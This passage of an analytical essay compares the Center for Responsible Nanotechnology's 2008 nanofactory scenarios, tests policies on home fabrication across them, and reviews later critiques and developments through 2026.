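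The terminology changes too, as officials at the National Nanotechnology Initiative, the American government's research programme, begin to use "molecular nanotechnology" for any intricate molecular structure. By 2011 people also apply "molecular manufacturing" to several existing techniques. By 2020 a third of all nanotechnologists are looking for new uses for large molecular structures, and people in the field regard this as a triumph for molecular manufacturing.

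Meanwhile the Nanofactory Collaboration, a group trying to build diamond atom by atom, can't raise money. Each delay reduces interest, and the lack of money causes further delays. The group produces its first small chunk of diamond only in 2018. By 2020 it claims that a few million dollars would pay for a nanofactory within five years, but nobody offers it. In 2022 it announces a complete blueprint for a system that could make products for $100 a kilogram. Existing techniques cost about $1,000 a milligram, ten million times as much. Most people say they have heard such claims before.

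Their reaction is understandable, because existing techniques have been improving by a factor of four each year and at that rate would close a ten-million-fold gap in about twelve years without a nanofactory. The Collaboration promises to close the gap in "a few more years", but has been slow so far.

This is the most sceptical of the stories, but its scepticism is about institutions, since the chemistry works and only the money is missing. Scenario 3 makes much the same assumption but has a far larger budget, and about $25 billion for manufacturing produces a nanofactory in four years. Both stories assume the performance that the National Research Council's committee had thought nobody could predict.

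Scenarios 2 and 6 also have in common that cruder technology satisfies demand and slows the development of nanofactories. The public is much better prepared in Scenario 2, because ordinary people have used fabbers for years and their standards carry over to nanofactories. In Scenario 6 the work stays in universities and companies, and the public no longer has the vocabulary to discuss what might be coming, so few people will be ready if the blueprint works.

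Nanowerk's index gives only the premise of "Breaking the Fever" (Scenario 8), that climate models severely understated the effects of global warming. The title suggests that something eventually brings the temperature down, but the index entry does not mention nanofactories.

### The eight side by side

| Scenario | First nanofactory | Who has it first | Open or secret | What drives development | How rules fare |
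|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Secret Military Development | 2017 | United States | Secret | Terrorism, military rivalry | Community labs close or go underground |
| 2. Positive Expectations | No date | No one named | Open | Open-source fabbers | Public accepts certified nanoblocks |
| 3. Negative Drivers | 2016; self-copying in 2018 | United States | Open | Pandemic and economic collapse | Hackers add self-copying to older models |
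| 4. Presidential Commission | Expected in September 2019 | Probably the Nanofactory Collaboration | Mostly open | Private research, fear of Russia | Limits on fabbers fail; nanoparticle rules stall research |
| 5. And Not a Drop to Drink | 2019 in public; earlier in secret | United States, then Singapore | Both | Water shortage | Singapore resists regulation; patent suits follow |
| 6. A Goal Postponed | None by 2022 | Nobody | Open | Profitable partial successes | No rules in the story |
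| 7. Newshound Notebook | By March 2018 | Unclear | Secret | Military spending | No arms control |
| 8. Breaking the Fever | — | — | — | Climate worse than forecast | — |

Most of the dates fall between 2016 and 2019, although CRN's guideline allowed anything up to 2022. The writers probably wanted a few years left to describe the consequences. In *Eight nanotechnology scenarios sketch possibilities*, a post on the Foresight Institute's blog, Christine predicted that many readers would find the dates too soon, and told them to insert dates they found plausible and keep reading. This works for most of the stories, because they depend more on the order of events than on the year. Scenario 2, for example, needs fabbers to be common well before nanofactories arrive, but it would make as much sense if both came twenty years later.

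Secret programmes lead to a scandal in Scenario 1, lawsuits in Scenario 5 and war in Scenario 7, while open development turns out fairly well in Scenarios 2 and 3. This is weak evidence for openness, because the same working group wrote all the stories and may simply have preferred it.

None of the first seven scenarios includes a functioning international administration for molecular manufacturing, although CRN had called for one and the working group was free to invent it.

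### Who makes the rules

Cascio also wrote four policy scenarios for CRN, separate from these eight, by combining two questions. The first is whether a central authority makes the rules or many people make decisions separately. The second is whether people take a "proactionary" approach, trying new technologies first and evaluating them afterwards, or a "precautionary" one, concentrating on limiting disasters. He used the same two questions for a set of climate scenarios, which Big Gav (2007), in *Green Tomorrows*, quoted at length that November. Cascio preferred distributed decisions but acknowledged that central authorities can often respond faster to sudden developments.

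Two of the four combinations have a central rule-maker. In the proactionary version of the climate set, governments and companies might try to engineer the climate, or even enforce environmental rules militarily. The precautionary version relies on regulation and energy efficiency, and Cascio thought it was arguably the default for Europe and Japan. The American government in Scenario 1 belongs in both, because it is precautionary about what its citizens may build but proactionary about its own projects.

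The Foresight Institute discussed CRN's two distributed scenarios in a blog post, *Nanotechnology*, which quotes Cascio's descriptions. Cascio called the proactionary one "Open Source Heaven/Open Source Apocalypse", because wide access to molecular manufacturing might help more people recognise and respond to threats, or might let a few angry individuals cause destruction without warning. He leaned towards the hopeful version. He admitted that humanity would not last long if everyone knew how to build a device that could blow up the planet, and that some of the dangers attributed to advanced molecular manufacturing came close to that. But he thought closed projects had a serious weakness, because their secrets tend to leak to determined criminals sooner than to the people who might defend against them.

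Phoenix and Treder had told Cascio much the same in 2006. The argument depends on whether defenders can make good use of what they know. If attack is much easier than defence, as Phoenix came to believe, a million well-informed defenders may not be able to stop one attacker.

The other distributed scenario is precautionary. Cascio named it "We Are As Gods, So We Might As Well Get Good At It", after a line by Stewart Brand, the publisher of the *Whole Earth Catalog*. People use the technology to deal with poverty, hunger and global warming, which gives them time to consider what future they want. Anyone who tries to seize power, including a government, faces a public that understands the technology and has access to it. Cascio thought this was, "sadly", the least likely of the four. One likely reason is that everyone with a nanofactory would have to be careful, and nobody could force them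 to be.

Foresight was more hopeful. It had its own project on decentralised security, and in its post it urged readers to keep examining whether distributed options could work. It also asked whether open approaches could provide both privacy and security. Scenario 2 offers a partial answer, in which a neighbourhood gains some security but loses considerable privacy. In 2016 activists in a high-crime part of Los Angeles put cheap cameras on their network and let anyone in the world watch. A year later the recordings clear someone wrongly convicted in a bombing case and identify another suspect. The police's own cameras could not have done this because of strict warrant requirements. Civil liberties groups object that the warrants exist to prevent abuse.

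### One policy in several futures

Limits on home fabrication are a good policy to test in the way CRN recommended, because they appear in three of the stories and turn out differently each time.

In Nanowerk's text of Scenario 1, the FAB Act's software controls on printers mostly work. Some owners keep unmodified machines, but newer models soon outperform them. The trouble comes from the act's wording, which leaves lawyers in the Colorado case arguing over whether the laboratory's chipmaking system counts as a "biological organism" just because it can duplicate itself under controlled conditions. The closures that follow also weaken a check on the state, because exposing the government's surveillance bugs takes skilled amateurs.

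In the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's *Presidential Commission on Molecular Manufacturing* (Scenario 4), the limits are instead meant to stop fabber owners from competing with established manufacturers. The commission finds that few, if any, of the restrictions were workable, and that they encouraged people who already wanted to use the machines disruptively. This finding is poor evidence about safety rules, because people may be quicker to evade a law that protects a company's profits than one that protects them from bombs.

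The limits in Scenario 2 are the only ones that people accept. They cover only unrestricted molecular machines and leave users with plenty to make. So the best version of the policy is probably a narrow one that legislators pass before an emergency, with a good supply of approved components. The law would also have to define what it forbids by what a machine can build. A ban on machines that copy themselves would cover the Colorado laboratory and perhaps even RepRap, which makes nothing more dangerous than plastic parts. A ban on "molecular manufacturing" would also be too broad in Scenario 6, where the phrase covers ordinary laboratory techniques by 2011.

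In Scenario 3, hackers install the self-copying upgrade on nanofactories as old as the second generation. They fail only with the first generation, because it has some odd protocols permanently built in. This is a reason to prefer physical limits to software ones. A home machine that can only join ready-made blocks would be safer than one that only its software prevents from making them. In Scenario 5, high charges for nanofactory technology are one reason regions turn against distant authorities. A certified supplier of nanoblocks that charged too much could face the same resentment.

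Limits on home machines would do almost nothing about Scenario 7, the most violent of the eight. Most of the money in that scenario goes to military programmes, and a government that wants weapons would not use restricted home machines to make them. A country with perfect domestic rules could therefore still need arms control.

The comparison can't show why the limits work in Scenario 2 and fail elsewhere, because the machines, the motives and the timing all change from one story to the next. A better test would change one thing at a time, for instance by adding the 2014 drone attacks from Scenario 1 to Scenario 2. Scenario 2's home fabbers might be able to make the same drones, and in Scenario 1 a single wave of attacks was enough to get the FAB Act through Congress.

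## What happened after publication, 2008 to 2026

In the press release that ScienceBlog carried, Treder called the scenarios "only a beginning" and hoped they would prompt a thorough investigation of the benefits and risks of nanofactories. They don't seem to have prompted one. There is no record of a government, university course or research programme using them, or of any effect on policy.

In a friendly post on the Foresight Institute's blog, Christine, who had only started reading the scenarios, told readers who found the dates too soon to insert their own. She also expected complaints that the scenarios read like science fiction, and replied that a forecast of the distant future that sounds like science fiction might be wrong, but one that doesn't is "definitely wrong". This is a fair argument against dismissing the scenarios for being strange, but it doesn't justify believing them,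 since many strange forecasts are wrong too.

It is unclear whether any of the eight scenarios ever appeared in *Nanotechnology Perceptions*, where CRN had planned to print them.

Even people who took molecular manufacturing seriously seem to have overlooked the scenarios. The recommended reading at the end of GiveWell's notes on its 2014 interview with Phoenix lists only CRN's studies of whether the technology is possible and how it might develop. A year later, GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* listed Phoenix and Treder's 2008 book chapter among its sources, but not the scenarios. GiveWell wanted to know how likely the danger was, and the scenarios could not help it estimate that.

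### How CRN faded

CRN lost its director, Treder, about a year after it published the scenarios. According to *Opening Remarks* (2010), from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), Treder ran CRN for six years from 2002 and then joined its board of advisors. Hughes wrote in *Big Changes Afoot for the IEET in 2012* (2011) that a promotion at Trinity College had left him with less time to run the IEET, so he persuaded Treder to become its full-time managing director. Treder had done that job for three years by December 2011, so he probably started around the end of 2008.

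Treder's departure probably explains much of the decline of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology (CRN), although neither founder is on record as giving a reason. Because CRN had no paid positions, it could not easily replace him. In November 2007 its home page described it as "completely dependent on small grants and individual contributions".

CRN never formally closed. Phoenix still used the title of director of research in 2014. When GiveWell compared the organisations in the field, it listed the Foresight Institute's 2013 revenue as $814,135 and CRN's as "not available". In June 2020, the web page with Phoenix's 2005 paper on development still had a banner calling the scenarios "New!".

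### Nordmann's objection

Eight months before the scenarios appeared, Nordmann, a philosopher and historian of science at Darmstadt, had published a serious criticism of CRN's kind of work. *If and Then* (Nordmann 2007) attacked a habit of argument that he found throughout the ethics of nanotechnology and called "foreshortening the conditional". Somebody starts with a possibility, such as molecular manufacturing within the next 20 to 50 years, and goes on to a demand, such as preparing now for an age of global abundance. People then forget the "if" and discuss an improbable future as though it were coming. A footnote named the abundance example as one of the main tenets of the "so-called" Center for Responsible Nanotechnology.

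His main target was the debate about human enhancement, so he gave CRN little more than the footnote, but most of his reasons apply to it too. He argued that ethical concern is scarce, and that devoting it to incredible futures leaves less for developments already under way. He also distinguished what is physically possible, meaning anything that does not contradict the laws of nature, from what is technically possible, meaning what humans can build. The theoretical case for nanofactories in 2007 was mostly that they were physically possible.

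Nordmann compared these arguments with a climate warning that also starts with an "if": "If current warming continues, the Netherlands will be submerged within a few decades." But people who hear it ask whether the warming will continue and whether anyone can stop it, which are questions about the present. The equivalent question for CRN was whether anything in a laboratory was leading towards a nanofactory.

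Nordmann also wanted an answer to that question. The physicist Richard Jones, who heard him speak near Edinburgh, reported in Soft Machines' *Against nanoethics* that Nordmann supported Jürgen Altmann's call for a scientific academy to determine whether molecular manufacturing was a real possibility. The National Research Council's 2006 review came close to being such an assessment, but its committee declined to give a verdict.

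CRN's defence was that the scenarios were meant for testing strategies and were not predictions. It wrote this for readers in general, not as a reply to Nordmann. The defence works quite well for the stories themselves, because eight incompatible futures can't all be inevitable, and a reader who compares them is less likely to take any one for granted.

It works less well for the introduction, where the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology described what would follow "when nanotechnology-enabled molecular manufacturing appears" and told readers to expect the technology relatively soon. Nordmann was complaining about exactly this use of "when". Workshop participants who accepted the guideline that nanofactories would arrive by 2022 likewise had no reason to ask whether they would arrive at all.

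In *No Future for Nanotechnology?*, Nordmann (2008) discussed three views of the future that Armin Grunwald, a German researcher in technology assessment, had distinguished: that it is already fixed and knowable, that it is open and depends on our decisions, and that history limits our choices without determining them. CRN held the first view about whether nanofactories would arrive and the second about nearly everything else.

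The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy had almost the opposite worry to Nordmann's. As Nordmann reported it, Dupuy thought that people who see the future as a choice among equally possible outcomes will never find an impending catastrophe credible, and that they must believe in it before they will act to avoid it. If Dupuy was right, CRN weakened its own warning about war by publishing it with seven other stories and saying that none was a prediction.

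In later work, Grunwald took a position between CRN's and Nordmann's. He thought that speculation has a place in reflection on future technologies, as long as people are clear about what kind of knowledge it rests on, but that it should never count as applied ethics.

Nordmann was right about the introduction, but his argument from scarcity is weaker against CRN than against publicly funded ethics programmes. CRN's founders were unpaid, and they might not otherwise have worked on the safety of nanoparticles, which Nordmann regarded as a real present problem. A small chance of a devastating war can also deserve some attention, but how much depends on the size of that chance, which CRN had no good way to estimate.

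### Phoenix changes his mind

In August 2014 Phoenix discussed the risks of molecular manufacturing with Nick Beckstead, a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Beckstead was looking into the technology for the Open Philanthropy Project, which wanted to know whether it could cause a global catastrophe. GiveWell published notes from the conversation.

Phoenix described two ways the technology might develop. In one, a secret government programme like the Manhattan Project works on several component technologies at once and designs products in advance, so that they are ready when the factory is. He thought this might take as few as ten years from the start, and that outsiders might get no warning. Some people expected to notice such a programme because many leading physicists and chemists would stop publishing, but he replied that it would not need the leading ones.

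The other way is the maker path, in which hobbyists and academics develop the technology gradually and publicly, in loose collaboration or competition, and society has time to adjust. Phoenix considered this safer because it had no military component and was less likely to give one country the kind of lead that could start a war. The notes describe this view as "a reversal from his previous position".

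They don't say when Phoenix changed his mind or why. In 2003 he had tentatively favoured a single international programme, and he and Treder had wanted home nanofactories that could not build unrestricted copies of themselves. By October 2008 he was already discussing, on the podcast The Future and You (2008), why molecular manufacturing might prove impossible to regulate. Losing confidence in regulation would have given him less reason to prefer a central programme, so this may have been a step towards his later view, though that is a guess.

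The maker path conflicts with the 2003 plan because it gives ordinary people the ability that the plan was designed to withhold. Phoenix wanted a project modelled on RepRap, the self-copying plastic printer, to develop computer-controlled molecular tools that could build more such tools. He was relying on these tools staying weak for a long time. He saw a reasonable chance that, with a well-planned start, makers could build objects about a micrometre on each side within five years, though without exponential growth. He did not expect them to produce a nanofactory soon, because that would take too many resources and too much coordination.

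Phoenix expected makers to start with DNA that assembles itself, and then to add tiny motors. This stage might last five to ten years, with machines placing billions of molecules per second. At ten billion per second, a machine would need about a hundred thousand years to place as many molecules as there are in a gram of water, about 3 × 10²². Makers would also have trouble seeing their work, because they would need to see things closer to one nanometre in size, and by Phoenix's figure an ordinary light microscope can't show anything much smaller than 100 nanometres.

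On either path, he expected that before anything advanced was built, there would be a "proto-nanofactory" with no onboard computer and general agreement among researchers that the technology was feasible. Exponential manufacturing would then need nanoscale computers, assembly lines instead of single robot arms, and materials that were both strong and conductive enough. He thought the materials could cause especially long delays.

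All this makes the scenarios' timelines look too short. The crash programme in "Negative Drivers" builds a nanofactory in four years, and China's secret programme in "Secret Military Development" takes eight. Phoenix thought in 2014 that it would take at least ten.

He estimated that the world was spending about $1 million a year on work relevant to molecular manufacturing, assuming there was no secret programme. He also said that working on it had limited scientists' careers since the mid-1990s. He blamed this partly on doubts about whether the technology was possible, and partly on leaders of the nanotechnology industry, who he believed had opposed it for fear that talk of its dangers would reduce funding for all nanotechnology. He knew of no promising way to change this.

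Phoenix wanted a group of experts to check his analysis before a donor started funding makers. They would also decide whether a secret state programme would probably lead to a devastating war, and whether the technology was too dangerous even for the maker path. If they approved, the donor could hire a few scientists to design cheap tools and projects for hobby groups. Asking for this review was sensible, because his case for the maker path depends heavily on the arms-race argument, which nobody outside his circle had tested in detail.

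The interview appears to be his last substantial public statement on the subject.

### The Open Philanthropy review

Beckstead's review, published in June 2015, was what GiveWell called a shallow overview. It was based mainly on conversations with Phoenix, Drexler, Jones, the physicist Philip Moriarty, and Adam Marblestone, a scientific adviser to the project. Beckstead disclosed that he had worked with Drexler at Oxford, and the review relies noticeably on Drexler's views.

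Beckstead found no scientific consensus on whether molecular manufacturing was feasible even in principle. The people he interviewed generally thought some form of it was plausible, but Moriarty expected it to work with only a limited range of materials. Jones doubted that anyone could get from soft, biological machinery to the hard machinery of a nanofactory. A 2004 Royal Society report had been dismissive, but Beckstead noted that its criticisms seemed to concern Drexler's older idea of free-moving assemblers, so it was unclear whether they applied to factories.

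Of the five interviewees, Phoenix and Drexler gave the shortest timelines. They thought a dangerous or socially transforming version of the technology might be possible within a decade, given substantial investment and agreement on how to proceed. The interviewees agreed that dangerous capabilities were extremely unlikely to surprise someone watching the field closely, unless a secret programme produced them, but they disagreed about how plausible such a programme was.

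In the review, Beckstead accepted much of CRN's account of what could go wrong if the technology worked. He thought nanofactories would probably make new weapons easier to design and cheap to produce in quantity, and guessed that drones and centrifuges for enriching uranium would be especially worrying. But he concluded that the technology did "not yet pose a significant risk". He thought policy research might have little effect before people agreed on feasibility and timing, and that it might be better to wait until they did.

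This is close to Nordmann's advice, though Beckstead did not dismiss the danger. It also conflicts with CRN's aim of having policy in place before the technology was near. Waiting is reasonable if there will be plenty of warning, but a secret programme of the kind Phoenix described would give none, and the review did not settle how likely such a programme was.

Beckstead was also unsure whether a donor should speed up the technology. Jones estimated that about $150 million over ten years, or fifteen times the annual spending Phoenix had estimated, would significantly expand the field. Meanwhile, the American government was budgeting more than $1.5 billion a year for nanotechnology of all kinds but had no focused effort on molecular manufacturing.

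### The dates and the record

Nobody had publicly shown a nanofactory by 2022, and nobody has as of late 2026. Nobody has announced the proto-nanofactory that Phoenix expected to come first, either. A government could be hiding one, as the American government does in two of the stories, but we would also expect a lack of public evidence if nobody had built one.

Home 3D printing developed roughly as "Positive Expectations" described, at least at first. The story begins with the 2008 release of RepRap, a real project that Adrian Bowyer had started in 2005. Home printers now cost a few hundred dollars, as they do in the story. But they still mostly make plastic objects, and their owners do not print their own solar cells or computer chips.

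"A Goal Postponed" came closest to what happened technically. In that story, researchers get very good at placing atoms on silicon and folding DNA, but nobody builds a nanofactory. In 2012 a team in Australia made a transistor from a single phosphorus atom, positioned in silicon with a scanning tunnelling microscope. In 2022 Zyvex Labs, a successor to the company in the story, put on sale a machine that draws patterns less than a nanometre wide on silicon. In the story, Zyvex builds atomically precise flat structures in 2011, which was the right direction but somewhat early.

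DNA construction fell much further behind the story. In 2017, researchers at Caltech assembled patterned sheets of DNA with an area of half a square micrometre, or about 0.7 micrometres on each side. In the story, DNA structures reach a tenth of a millimetre that year, about 140 times as wide.

The world also had a pandemic, though a far milder one than the Rot in "Negative Drivers". In the story, developing a vaccine takes about five years and requires a crash programme in molecular manufacturing. The first Covid-19 vaccines took less than a year and came from ordinary biotechnology, so the emergency gave governments little reason to pay for nanofactories. Small drones, another part of CRN's warning, have become a major weapon, most visibly in Ukraine, but conventional factories and workshops make them without molecular manufacturing.

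"A Goal Postponed" deserves only modest credit for being right. It was the only one of the eight stories in which nobody had a nanofactory by CRN's deadline, and a set that includes such a story will seem prescient if the technology fails to arrive. In the story, the delay is due to a shortage of money, and whether that is the real reason is still open. Drexler told GiveWell that progress had stalled because researchers could not agree on feasibility or on a route, which is fairly close to the story's explanation. Jones thought progress had been slow mainly because the science is hard. If so, the few million dollars that the story's researchers ask for would not have bought them a nanofactory.
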